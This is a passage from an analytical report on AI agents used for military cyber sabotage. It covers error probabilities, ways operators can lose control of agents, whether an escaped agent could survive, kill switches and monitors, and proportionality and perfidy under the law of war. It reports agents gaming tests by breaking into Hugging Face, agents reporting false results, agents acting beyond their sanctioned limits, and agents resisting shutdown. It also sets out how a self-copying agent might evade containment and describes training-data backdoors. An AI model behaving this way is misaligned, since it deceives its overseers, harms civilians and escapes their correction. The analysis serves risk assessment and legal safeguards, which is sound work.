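A long operation gives the attacker many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it takes 200 steps, and each has a 1 percent chance of touching a system outside the target. If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance that all 200 steps stay inside the target is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore about 87 percent.

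Real errors are seldom independent, because they tend to share causes. If an agent mistakes a civilian server for an army one, every step it takes on that server is an error. Suppose the 200 steps fall into 20 groups of ten, and each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The operation then has only 20 independent chances to go wrong, so the probability of any error drops to 18 percent. But an operation that goes wrong will include at least ten errors.

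Checking each step before the agent takes it also lowers the risk. A check that catches nine errors in ten reduces the risk per step to 0.1 percent and the risk for the whole operation to 18 percent. A second check that catches nine in ten of the remaining errors reduces the risk for the whole operation to 2 percent. If the second checker is a copy of the same AI model using the same faulty map, it may catch none of those errors.

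| Assumption about the 200 steps | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, no checking | 87% | 2.3 |
| Right or wrong in groups of ten, no checking | 18% | 11 |
| All right or all wrong together, no checking | 1% | 200 |
| Independent, one check that catches 90% | 18% | 1.1 |
| Independent, two such checks with different blind spots | 2% | 1 |
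| Independent, two such checks with the same blind spots | 18% | 1.1 |

Some evidence suggests that agents' errors cluster. The 19 unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests fell in only ten runs, whereas random scattering would have spread them over about 18. Some tasks may have been more likely than others to prompt such actions. Whatever the cause, a commander who knew only the average number of errors would overestimate how many operations would have one small mistake and underestimate how many would have several.

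The 87 percent figure also counts every contact with an outside system as an error, although most such contacts do no damage. Reading the wrong directory on a civilian server is much less serious than deleting it. If only five of the 200 steps can do damage, the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is about 5 percent, and a check that catches nine errors in ten reduces it to half a percent. This is a good reason to concentrate human review on those few steps, but it works only if somebody can identify them in advance. Morris failed to do so with his worm, because he thought that none of its steps would do any harm.

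### What an agent changes

Agents could reduce one kind of spread by letting a state choose its targets. In a "digital blitz" that used agents instead of a worm, a state could attack 30 ministries and companies and leave the rest alone, whereas NotPetya's makers had to accept whatever their program reached. Some damage would still spread, because the chosen victims would share suppliers and networks with others. A state that could limit the damage also might not try to. The researchers who coined the term HACCA note that states have gone ahead with past operations even when the damage was likely to spread.

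The researchers also describe three ways operators could lose control of an agent. One is misalignment, in which the agent pursues something other than what its operator wanted, because of a design flaw or behaviour that emerged in training. In their example, an agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals.

Misalignment often begins with a goal that is easy to measure. A handler who wants to delay an army's ammunition might judge the agent by how few lorries leave the depot. The agent may find the town's traffic lights easier to break into than the depot. If it turns them all red, no lorries leave, but ambulances are stuck in the same traffic. In worse cases, an agent might appear obedient while it pursues another goal, or resist being shut down. The evidence for this deliberate deception comes mostly from experiments. However, agents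 broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to improve their test scores, which showed that pursuing a measurable goal can do damage outside the laboratory.

An adversary can also exploit the agent, as when the depot's defenders redirect it with a planted note, or could start much earlier by corrupting its training data. According to one estimate, corrupting as little as 0.1 percent of that data can significantly change a model's behaviour. A corrupted agent might pass every test and misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger in the field.

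The third pathway is interaction among several agents, each of which may be working as designed. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and drove American share prices down faster than people could respond. Sabotage agents could interact in a similar way. Suppose two allied states each send an agent into a company that serves both an enemy army and several hospitals. One agent disables the main server and leaves the backup running for the hospitals. The other, having found the main server working, disables the backup. Together they cut off the hospitals, which neither state intended. Even close allies are reluctant to tell each other where their hackers are working, so they would find it hard to rule this out.

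In this last example both operators could still stop their agents at any time, so better obedience would not have helped.

### Could an escaped agent survive?

An agent that its operator no longer controls still needs a computer that stays on. Dubber and Lazar accept that a single model in one data centre is fragile, but they argue that once an agent has copied itself to networks around the world, seizing one machine or cutting one cable no longer stops it.

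Dubber and Lazar also imagine an agent whose model is split into parts that run on machines in different regions, with spare copies of each part. If defenders removed some of the machines, the rest could replace them. The defenders would have to find every fragment, and with billions of vulnerable devices online, they might never be certain they had found them all. Dubber and Lazar conclude that such agents "resist containment in ways no physical system can".

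#### Size and cost

A worm is small and runs on almost any computer, while a leading AI model is large and needs specialised chips that most offices don't have. NotPetya was a few hundred kilobytes, which an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second can send in well under a tenth of a second. The files of a leading model often total terabytes, and one terabyte takes about 22 hours to send over the same connection.

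Dubber and Lazar concede that a model spread across distant machines would be slow and need a lot of bandwidth, but regard these as engineering problems that a well-resourced state could solve within a few years. They answer the objection that such large transfers would expose the agent by noting that hackers have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies, including the health insurer Anthem and the phone company AT&T, without anyone noticing in time. This is a fair answer about moving the files, but it is less convincing about running the model afterwards, because the chips are expensive and their owner will usually look into unexplained use.

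An agent that doesn't steal its computing power has to pay for it. If one copy needs eight chips that each rent for $2.50 an hour, it costs $480 a day, or about $175,000 a year. A hundred copies would cost about $17.5 million a year. Crime can bring in that much money. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but a state protects them and helps them use the proceeds.

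#### Removal, drift and pursuit

A population of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it, and shrinks if each makes fewer. At an average of 0.8, a thousand copies will dwindle to about 107 after ten rounds, while at 1.2 they will grow to about 6,200. Defenders have to find every copy to wipe the agent out, as Dubber and Lazar say, but to contain it they only need to keep the average below one. The researchers who coined the term HACCA think concerted effort by the authorities could hold escaped agents to a stable nuisance, which they call the "roaches of the internet".

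An escaped agent's goals could also drift as it adapts and copies itself, because they are not fixed in the way a worm's instructions are. To remain the same threat, it would have to resist both this drift and its developer's attempts to regain control. Drift could make the agent more or less dangerous, and nobody knows which is more likely.

Even rival major powers have reasons to hunt such an agent, because it could harm any of them. But they might prefer to capture it, which would be worse for everyone else. Any hunt would need cooperation between governments, police forces and the companies that rent out computing power. Large networks of hijacked computers have survived for years despite such efforts. Militias in Myanmar protect online scam centres in return for a share of the money, and a similar group might shelter an agent by hosting its computers if the agent paid well.

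On balance, the researchers expect that early agents would struggle to sustain themselves and might die out before doing much damage. They are less confident about later agents, especially if AI systems learn to improve continuously from experience, and they warn that there may be little notice before agents get better at surviving. Their view of how long early agents would survive seems reasonable, but an agent can do a great deal of harm in a short time. NotPetya did most of its damage within a day or so, and an agent that lasted only a week could do far more.

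### Ways to call an attack off

#### Kill switches

A kill switch is a signal or condition that makes a program stop. The most famous one was in WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment. The United States and Britain attributed the worm to North Korea. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency had built a tool to exploit that flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the tool.

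That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it for about $10 to study the infections. This also slowed the outbreak dramatically, because the worm stopped whenever it received an answer from that address. It is still unclear whether the worm's creators meant this as a kill switch. It may have been a clumsy way to detect that a researcher was examining the program.

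By then WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the disruption led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Registering the address did not restore files the worm had already encrypted. It also didn't protect computers that couldn't reach the address, and versions without the switch soon appeared. A variant stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC more than a year later.

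WannaCry's kill switch worked for anyone who found it, including its victims. A state would want one that only its own people could use. Mozi, a network of hijacked household devices, had something like this. It became largely inactive in 2023 after somebody sent it a shutdown command. The command carried the makers' digital signature, so it came either from them or from somebody who had their key. Private switches can therefore work across many machines.

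A stop signal to an agent, like any other message to it, may fail to arrive or may reveal the sender. An enemy who discovered the kill switch could use it to end the operation, and an agent built to overcome security measures might find the switch and disable it.

One proposal is to send a second, simpler AI system along to watch the agent and shut it down if its behaviour looks wrong, without needing contact with their operators. The researchers who coined the term HACCA want such a monitor to stop the agent in doubtful cases, but they stress that most of these safeguards are immature or untested. Commanders who repeatedly lose operations to false alarms will also want a less sensitive monitor.

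#### Expiry dates and self-deletion

An expiry date ends an operation without any signal. Stuxnet's makers set it to expire in 2012, but by then it had spread far beyond its target. An agent sent to delay a depot's deliveries until Friday could expire on Friday night, which would prevent most of the long-term danger but not the damage done before then. The agent must also be unable to change the date, since an agent that can alter files on other people's computers may be able to alter its own.

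An agent designed to delete itself must first detect that its task is finished. Each copy it has made must detect this too, and a copy that has lost contact with the others may continue a task that no longer serves a purpose.

#### Target lists

A target list limits what a program may damage. Because it works before the harm occurs, it can prevent more damage than any method of stopping an attack that has gone wrong. Stuxnet in effect carried such a list, which is why it did so little physical damage outside Natanz, while NotPetya had no comparable limit.

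A target list fails when it goes out of date, for example when an army moves its records to a civilian company's server. It also offers little protection when military and civilian users share a target. An accurate list of the networks that the Ukrainian army used could have included KA-SAT, and the German wind turbines would still have lost their connection. A saboteur can narrow the list to particular customers or machines, but only with detailed knowledge of the supplier's network.

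### What remains after the attack stops

None of these methods brings back lost data. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had included no working way to restore the files, so even they could not have undone the damage. Maersk reinstalled some 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. It recovered a crucial directory of its users and machines only because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana before NotPetya reached the copy there.

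An attacker can prepare to undo the damage by encrypting data and keeping the key, or by locking people out of a system without changing it. These methods come closest to a true recall, and an agent could use them as easily as it could delete files. But handing over the key may identify the attacker, and the victim has to believe that the key will work. Even if it does, it can't undo the effects of the days without the system, when a hospital may have postponed operations or sent patients elsewhere.

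Trust in data takes longer to restore than the data itself. Suppose an attacker who had altered 200 of an army supply command's 20,000 stock records corrects them all and informs the command. The staff would have only the enemy's assurance that the records were right. If checking a record against the shelves takes five minutes, checking all of them takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly a month's work for ten people. An honest list of the 200 changes would shorten the job to a couple of days for one person, if the staff trusted it. But an agent that deleted itself when it finished may have left no such list, even for its own handler.

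## When would sabotage by an agent be proportionate under the law of war?

An attacker often cannot undo the damage, so what its commanders must consider before launching is important. In an armed conflict, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The rule is in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Only death, injury and damage to civilian objects count as harm. The advantage has to be concrete and direct, so a commander can count a two-day delay to the enemy's ammunition supply before a planned crossing, but not a vague hope of demoralising the enemy. CCDCOE's *Proportionality* describes the rule as customary law, which means it also binds states that have not ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

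Article 57 lists the precautions that go with the rule. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must choose methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 guide by legal experts whom CCDCOE brought together, applies the same duties to cyberattacks in Rule 113 (proportionality) and Rules 114 to 120 (precautions). The manual is not binding on states, but government lawyers often use it as a starting point.

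Lawyers judge an attack by what its planners could reasonably expect, whatever happened afterwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, accepts that an attack that harmed civilians may have been lawful if its planners took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. But an attack that its planners expected to kill fifty civilians for a trivial gain is unlawful even if nobody dies.

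No treaty gives a number for "excessive". *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity*, a legal study, calls civilian lives and military advantage "incommensurable values", meaning they have no common unit. Military lawyers' proposed definitions of the word range from "unreasonable" damage to damage that would shock the conscience. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a stricter standard for convicting an individual, requiring that the harm be "clearly" excessive relative to the "overall" advantage.

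These rules apply only during an armed conflict, and the ICRC's *Cyber Warfare* acknowledges that it is unclear when a cyber operation that destroys nothing physical could start one. Much of the sabotage described so far took place outside any declared war between attacker and victim, and other law governs it. *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law* (Schmitt, 2012) distinguishes two legal meanings of "attack". An "armed attack" entitles a state to use force in self-defence, while an "attack" in the law of war, the only sense that matters here, is a particular kind of military operation within a conflict.

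### Which operations count as attacks

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Lawyers agree that an operation's effects can make it violent, so a cyber operation that will foreseeably kill someone or wreck a machine is an attack. They disagree about operations that stop a system from working without breaking it. The disagreement matters because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks.

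Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, counted 24 states that had used the term "attack" in published positions. Six required physical harm or something close to it, twelve also counted some loss of function, and six left the question open. Most states have not taken a position, so a two-to-one majority among those that have does not settle the law. Classifying the positions also takes some judgement. New Zealand counts loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists it among the states that don't require physical damage, while Biggio and Kastelic think the phrase covers only permanent loss.

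Israel takes the strictest position, arguing that the law has always required physical damage for an operation to count as an attack, which is why nobody has treated economic sanctions or most signal jamming as attacks. In its view, cutting the power to a military airfield would be an attack if it was expected to make an aircraft crash, but the power cut alone would not be. Ireland replies that on this reading an operation to disable a civilian electricity, banking or communications network might escape the rules that protect civilians. The ICRC agrees with Ireland and regards any operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, whatever the means.

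Other positions fall in between. Most of the Tallinn experts counted a loss of function as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical components, but they disagreed about cases where reinstalling software is enough. France asks whether the adversary has to do something to get the system working again, even if the loss is temporary. The French test is clear in most cases, but it also covers trivial ones, such as a computer that only needs restarting. The United States has listed relevant factors, such as the nature and scope of the effects, but has not set a threshold.

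Whether the Viasat attack caused damage may depend on the test used. The company had to replace its customers' modems, which on its face meets the Tallinn experts' condition. But Israel says that damage is a technical fact that does not depend on how the victim chooses to deal with the problem. If technicians could have repaired the modems by reloading their software, the replacements would not count as damage under Israel's test.

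#### Is data an object?

A related dispute is whether data is an "object". If it is, deleting data destroys an object, and civilian data has the same protection as a civilian building. Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 states that had addressed this. Seven said that data is an object, two (Israel and Denmark) said that it is not, and two were undecided. Those who say it is not, including most of the Tallinn experts, argue that an object is something people can see and touch. They still accept that deleting data can be an attack if it will foreseeably hurt people or damage physical things. The ICRC thinks that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical files, tax records and bank accounts, from this protection would leave a serious gap in the law.

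Treating data as an object restrains the attacker in some cases, but it also makes military data a target in its own right, separate from the building and server that hold it. If deleting a database and bombing the data centre offer a similar advantage, Article 57 may then require the attacker to delete the database.

The table applies these readings to the three forms of sabotage, assuming a military target and no expected harm to people or physical things unless the table mentions it.

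| Operation | If only physical harm counts | If loss of function counts too | If data is also an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: flooding a propaganda website | Not an attack | Not an attack for France, which compares it to jamming a broadcast | No difference, since the data survives |
| Denial of service: locking a depot's staff out of their schedule | Not an attack | Attack | Attack |
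| Data corruption: deleting the schedule | Not an attack | Attack if the depot's system stops working | Attack |
| Data corruption: quietly altering stock records | Attack only if someone will foreseeably be hurt or something damaged | Unclear, because the system still runs | Probably an attack |
| Falsified intelligence: adding nonexistent aircraft to radar data | Attack only if it will foreseeably cause, say, a crash | Unclear, because the radar still runs | Arguably an attack, if the agent alters stored data |

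The loss-of-function test is a poor fit for quiet alteration of data. A database with 200 false entries still works in the narrow sense that it responds to every query, but its users may be worse off than if it had shut down. Germany's definition fits such cases better because it covers harmful effects on the information stored in a system. Pakistan goes further than most states by classing disinformation that spreads fear and chaos among civilians as a cyberattack.

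Commanders must still take constant care to spare civilians in an operation below the threshold, and hospitals and humanitarian organisations have special protection. Article 48 of the Protocol also requires states to direct their "operations", a wider word than "attacks", only against military objectives. But no rule requires anyone to weigh the civilian harm from such an operation against the military gain.

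### Does knock-on harm count?

Suppose a state cuts off a power line that supplies both a barracks and a hospital, and patients in intensive care die when their machines stop. According to CCDCOE, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States have said they count foreseeable indirect harm of this kind when deciding whether an operation is an attack. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) says that attackers assessing proportionality must consider all reasonably foreseeable effects, direct and indirect, including harm to people who rely on shared infrastructure for essential services.

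"Reasonably foreseeable" still leaves room for argument. Israel requires some likelihood that the harm will occur and a close enough causal link between it and the act. CCDCOE also warns against assuming that "foreseeable" means the same thing in every rule. A planner who knows that a server holds hospital records can foresee that patients may suffer if it fails. It is much harder to say whether the same planner should foresee that a freight company's customers include pharmacies, one of which is the only supplier of a rare drug.

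Many consequences that people would complain about do not count in the proportionality assessment. If 300 patients have to wait a month for routine appointments, the delay alone is neither death nor injury. Lost wages and unpaid benefits do not count either, although a state that treats data as an object would count the deleted benefit records.

The rival definitions of an attack differ less once indirect harm is counted. Even Israel's definition covers a power cut that will foreseeably crash an aircraft, and by the same reasoning it should cover one that will foreseeably harm patients on ventilators. The definitions differ most over operations that disrupt civilian life for weeks without clearly putting anyone in physical danger. Agents could make such operations cheap and common, so the disagreement may matter more as states use agents.

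### A depot and a hospital on one server

An invented case shows how the assessment might work. The army from the earlier example still wants to delay the enemy's ammunition for two days before crossing the river. The depot keeps its schedule on a commercial server that also holds a civilian hospital's patient records. The handler can tell the agent to wipe the depot's database or only to lock the staff out of it. Technical staff and a doctor estimate the probabilities and the harm.

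| Outcome | Expected harm to patients if it happens | Probability if the agent wipes | Probability if the agent locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the depot loses its data | None | 80% | 97% |
| The hospital loses its records for a day | 1 serious injury | 15% | 2.5% |
| The hospital works without its records for a week | 4 deaths and 10 serious injuries | 5% | 0.5% |
| Average over all outcomes | | 0.2 deaths, 0.65 serious injuries | 0.02 deaths, 0.075 serious injuries |

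The average of 0.2 deaths is a more informative measure of the civilian harm from wiping the database than either the most likely result or the worst case. The most likely result is that no patient suffers, so a commander who looked only at that would ignore a one-in-five chance of hurting someone, while looking only at the worst case would mean treating four deaths as certain. The Protocol doesn't mention averages, but Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, criticise the common habit of treating certainty as a fixed threshold. Their criticism supports giving some weight to a small chance of serious harm.

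Most commanders would probably accept an average of 0.2 deaths if the delay would spare their troops heavy shelling during the crossing. They would find those deaths much harder to justify if the delay merely inconvenienced the depot for an afternoon. Even if wiping the database passes the proportionality test, it may still be unlawful, because locking the database reduces the expected deaths to a tenth. Article 57 requires the commander to choose locking if it would delay the ammunition about as well and the agent can feasibly do it.

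The attacker also has to revise the assessment when new facts emerge. Suppose the agent enters the server and discovers that the hospital keeps its only backup there. Any damage that reaches the hospital will now leave it without records for a week, so the wipe carries a 20 percent chance of four deaths, or 0.8 deaths on average, which is four times the figure the commander approved. If the harm now looks excessive, somebody has to suspend the attack, and if the agent cannot contact its handler, only the agent can do so.

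Commanders who approve many such operations should also consider the total expected harm. Fifty wipes like this one would cause about ten deaths on average, and if the results are independent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one hospital would lose its records for a week. Although each approval might have been reasonable on its own, after a few bad outcomes the planners could no longer claim that they did not expect them.

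The threshold dispute affects whether a state does this calculation at all. A state that requires physical harm might decide that it does not reasonably expect injury if there is an 80 percent chance that nobody will be hurt. It would then not consider the wipe an attack and would not have to assess proportionality. A state that counts deletion as enough would consider the wipe an attack whatever the chance of injury. If it also treats data as an object, it has to count the hospital's lost records as damage, even if no patient is harmed.

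### When the agent chooses the target

The commander could do this calculation because the target was fixed. Staff could find out who else used the server, the doctor could estimate the harm from a day without records, and everyone knew what the army stood to gain from the delay. If the handler only tells the agent to delay the ammunition, the commander has no particular server to ask about, because the civilian harm and the military advantage both depend on which target the agent later chooses.

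Averaging expected deaths over the agent's possible choices does not settle whether the sabotage is proportionate. Suppose the agent has a 90 percent chance of picking the depot's schedule, with 0.02 expected deaths, and a 10 percent chance of picking the substation that powers the whole district, with three expected deaths. The average is about 0.32 deaths, which a commander might accept. But if the agent picks the substation, three expected deaths for a two-day delay may well be excessive, and the chance that it would have picked the schedule doesn't excuse that attack. Lawyers have not settled whether the "attack" in such a case is the launch of the agent or each thing it does afterwards. Treating the launch as the only attack would let a state justify a disproportionate strike by pointing to an acceptable average.

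A commander can still assess a short, closed list by checking every target and removing any that would fail. This takes more work than assessing one target, but the method is the same. A commander cannot do this for an open-ended category such as "anything the depot depends on", because it includes the district's electricity and water.

An agent with no effective limits on its targets may break a more basic rule than proportionality. Article 51(4) forbids indiscriminate attacks, however great the military advantage. Such attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective and those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Biggio and Kastelic give the example of a wiper that spreads uncontrollably across a data centre's civilian and military files.

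### Can an agent make the judgement?

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that weighing civilian lives against military advantage requires a human being. An agent can produce a number, but there is no agreed set of right answers to train or test it on, and courts have decided few cases. A person who orders an attack can also explain the decision and answer for it. Some writers therefore want a human to deliberate over each use of force. The ICRC has asked states to consider whether increasingly autonomous cyber operations need limits beyond those in existing law.

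One answer is that people can make the judgement beforehand. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, trace this view in American policy. A US delegation told a group of government experts that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little judgement, even with full control of the weapon. The delegation argued that designers can build human judgement into the automation. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons accordingly concentrated on design and testing, and called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it did not apply to cyberspace systems, so it set no direct rule for agents like those discussed here.

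For the depot, advance judgement might mean a list of three approved targets, permission to lock but not delete, and an order to stop if the agent finds medical data on the same server. A lawyer can review these limits before launch, but they can go out of date, and so can the estimate of the military advantage. If the army cancels its crossing on Wednesday afternoon, delaying the ammunition may no longer bring any concrete advantage, and even a small risk to patients would then be excessive. An agent in a network without an outside connection would carry on regardless. Short time limits reduce this risk, as does sending the agent only when plans are firm.

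Agents may also be better than people at finding out who would suffer from an attack. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* recommends assessing how military and civilian networks connect, what secondary effects an attack might have, and which systems serve specially protected users. A small human team might have time to examine only a few connections, while an agent could read a target server's records, trace every system that uses it and report within an hour that one of them orders blood for a hospital. Article 57 requires every feasible precaution, and better tools make more precautions feasible, so a state that had such an agent might have trouble justifying a decision not to use it.

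The argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it. The tests and incidents described earlier mostly show whether agents can break in and whether they respect their limits. They don't show how well an agent predicts harm to patients. Some of those agents also reported false results or acted on mistaken assumptions. Overlooking the hospital would make it easier for an agent to finish its task, so a separate agent or a person should check its map.

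Agents seem better suited to gathering the facts than to deciding what those facts justify. A handler could still safely let an agent call off an attack, because doing so wrongly loses some military advantage, while wrongly going ahead may kill people. The handler could therefore let the agent narrow the operation on its own but require human approval to widen it.

#### An attempt to score human control

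Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, try to put a number on whether a state has enough control over a cyber weapon. They score it from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene, and can audit it afterwards. Overriding gets the largest weight, 0.30. They then set a minimum score that rises with the probability π that the target is civilian:

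minimum score = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

The study sets R, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, at 15. The minimum is then 0.875 if π is 0.85, and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian. Stuxnet scores 0.44. None of the eleven real operations in the study comes close to the minimum.

The authors acknowledge that their weights are illustrative and that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. The ratio also assumes that advantage and harm have a common unit, but "excessive" is so hard to define because they have none. An overall score can hide a serious weakness too. By their calculation, a weapon that scores only 0.60 for overriding and perfectly on everything else gets 0.88 overall and passes the lower minimum, so they also require a check of each component. The scores may help a state compare its systems, but good control does not make an attack proportionate,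 because a commander with complete control over an agent can still order it to do something excessive.

### Ruses, perfidy and falsified intelligence

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. An agent that adds a nonexistent squadron to the enemy's database is using a ruse. Its handler should still consider where it places the squadron, because the enemy may bomb that location. If the agent places it at a civilian airport, the deception could kill people even though the agent itself damages nothing.

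Perfidy is a much narrower kind of deception, in which one side kills, injures or captures an enemy by making them believe that the law of war protects someone, intending to betray that belief. It would be perfidy if the agent recorded its own side's armed vehicles in the enemy's database as ambulances and the vehicles opened fire after the enemy let them pass. Article 37 would not cover the deception if the vehicles only delivered supplies, because it would not have killed, injured or captured anyone. Article 38 separately forbids misuse of the red cross and other protective signs, though lawyers disagree about whether a database entry or a network address is such a sign.

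#### When a machine is deceived

Article 37 refers to "inviting the confidence of an adversary", a phrase written with human adversaries in mind. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a legal exercise, describes attackers who kill a diabetic commander by taking over his insulin pump with malware that poses as a medical provider. The pump accepts the false identity, but the commander never sees it. The Tallinn experts disagreed over a similar case because some thought only a human can have confidence in anything.

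White, Kwik and Velenczei discuss a military version in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). An AI system identifies an approaching convoy as medical from its electronic signals and advises against firing, and the convoy then releases armed drones. They argue that this is perfidy if people designed the deception for that purpose, because the enemy held its fire after relying on a protected signal, whether a soldier or a machine read it. Otherwise, training an AI to respect ambulances would make an army more vulnerable, and armies would have a reason to stop doing it. Their reading stretches the words "confidence" and "believe", but it fits the purpose of the perfidy rule better than the alternative.

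The argument covers only deliberate deception. If an agent devised the deception by itself, a state could claim that it had intended none, and investigators might need access to the agent to show otherwise, which would be impossible if the agent had deleted itself.

#### A defensive agent that poses as the Red Cross

Kwik and Wiese (2025), in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, consider an agent that only defends its own network. Its designers reward it for reducing the number of successful attacks and let it learn by trial and error. It may learn from past data that attackers leave the ICRC's systems alone more often than others. If it can already set up decoys, it may then disguise a military server as one of the ICRC's, without being told to and possibly without its operators knowing.

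Kwik and Wiese conclude that an agent that deceives an attacker by misusing a protective emblem would not commit perfidy, because it is not killing, injuring or capturing anyone. The misuse would still be unlawful. The prohibition is absolute, so it applies whether or not the operators intended or foresaw the misuse, and whether the deceived attacker was a person or another AI agent. Posing as an ordinary civilian network seems permissible if the agent only defends itself. It is disputed whether an agent may pose as the enemy's own network.

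The case is hypothetical, but the agent's steps resemble what OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The harm would extend beyond one server, because attackers who learn that some apparent ICRC systems are military have less reason to spare genuine ICRC systems.

Kwik and Wiese propose training defensive agents not to imitate listed identities, though they expect technical difficulties. They also support a digital emblem, now being tested by the ICRC, with certificates that an agent would be very unlikely to forge. An attacking state's agents need similar limits. An agent told to make the enemy hold its fire until noon might find that marking every vehicle as an ambulance works best, so its handler should forbid it beforehand from imitating any protected identity.

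### Legal review of an agent that adapts

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Rule 110 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies this requirement to cyber operations. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) advises states on these reviews, but it predates AI agents by many years. Nayak and colleagues report that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. This is weak evidence that no state has reviewed one at all, because the Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews.

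Reviewers first have to define the system under review, because an agent's behaviour depends on the AI model, its tools, its instructions and the limits on its targets. Changing any of these could change what the agent does, so reviewers can infer little about one combination from the approval of another. An agent that keeps learning after deployment could also change without anyone issuing a new version.

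Reviewers also have to rely heavily on tests. If an agent completes 300 independent and realistic runs without breaking its limits, they can be about 95 percent confident that it would break them in fewer than 1 percent of such runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests overstepped far too often to meet either standard. Even a perfect record applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy network may differ from them in unknown ways. The tests should also include attempts to deceive the agent, since an enemy could disguise a hospital's server as a military one.

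The phrase "some or all circumstances" lets reviewers approve an agent with conditions instead of approving or banning it outright. They could approve it for locking systems on networks that analysts have already mapped, but forbid it to delete data or enter networks that civilians share. A handler would then write these limits into each task.

A state also has to decide how to handle changes to the agent. It could freeze the approved version, but the agent would gradually fall behind the enemy's defences. It could instead repeat the tests after every change and consult lawyers only when the results differ, which is faster but works only if the tests catch the differences that matter. Nayak and colleagues want each review panel to include an independent AI expert and to deposit its findings with the ICRC within 90 days. States would probably resist, because findings detailed enough to be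 useful could also reveal the agent's capabilities to an enemy.

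## Has cyber sabotage led to wider conflict so far?

No state is publicly known to have answered another state's cyberattack with armed force. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, note that there is at least as much evidence that cyber capabilities calm international crises as that they cause or worsen them. Wider conflict can also mean a response short of war, such as a harsher cyberattack. Researchers have looked for both kinds of response in the record of past operations and in experiments that ask people how they would respond.

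### The record between rival states

In the Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Valeriano and Jensen used an earlier version of the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, covering 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They reasoned that if cyber operations escalated, most victims would retaliate within a year, and more severely. Victims responded with a cyber operation within a year in only 89 cases, about a third. Of these responses, 54 were minor, such as a defaced website or a limited denial of service. Most of the other 35 were American counterstrikes against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. No response scored above six on the ten-point severity scale, and few were more severe than the original operation.

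These figures cover only replies in cyberspace, so the 89 would not include sanctions, indictments or air strikes. The claim that no state has replied with force is based on the wider historical record, which is probably reliable here because air strikes are hard to hide.

Valeriano and Jensen also found that only 11 of the 272 operations, or 4 percent, won even a temporary political concession, and each of those 11 came with other pressure such as sanctions or military threats. Their 2018 book, written with Ryan Maness, put the share at 5.7 percent of 192 episodes, which is also 11. *Cyber Strategy*, a review of the book in Comment Central, calls this finding misleading because most of the operations were not meant to force a concession. A spy who steals the plans of a fighter aircraft has succeeded even if the victim concedes nothing. The figure also provides little direct evidence about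 escalation, though it suggests that states have had little to gain from stepping up their attacks.

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Lonergan and Lonergan (2023) combined several collections of incidents and traced how the United States and four rivals (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) responded to each other over time. They chose cases in which escalation seemed most likely. Their results chapter, *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace*, reports little sign that spying campaigns frightened either side into escalating. The United States was more willing to use cyber operations against Iran and North Korea, which are weaker, but Lonergan and Lonergan judge that none of this activity was escalatory.

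Case studies can trace how one side's decision affected the other side, which a count cannot do. But the United States is a party to all four of these rivalries. It has unusually strong reasons to avoid war with China and Russia, and many other ways to put pressure on Iran. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about two neighbours with a disputed border and no such alternatives.

### Experiments with people

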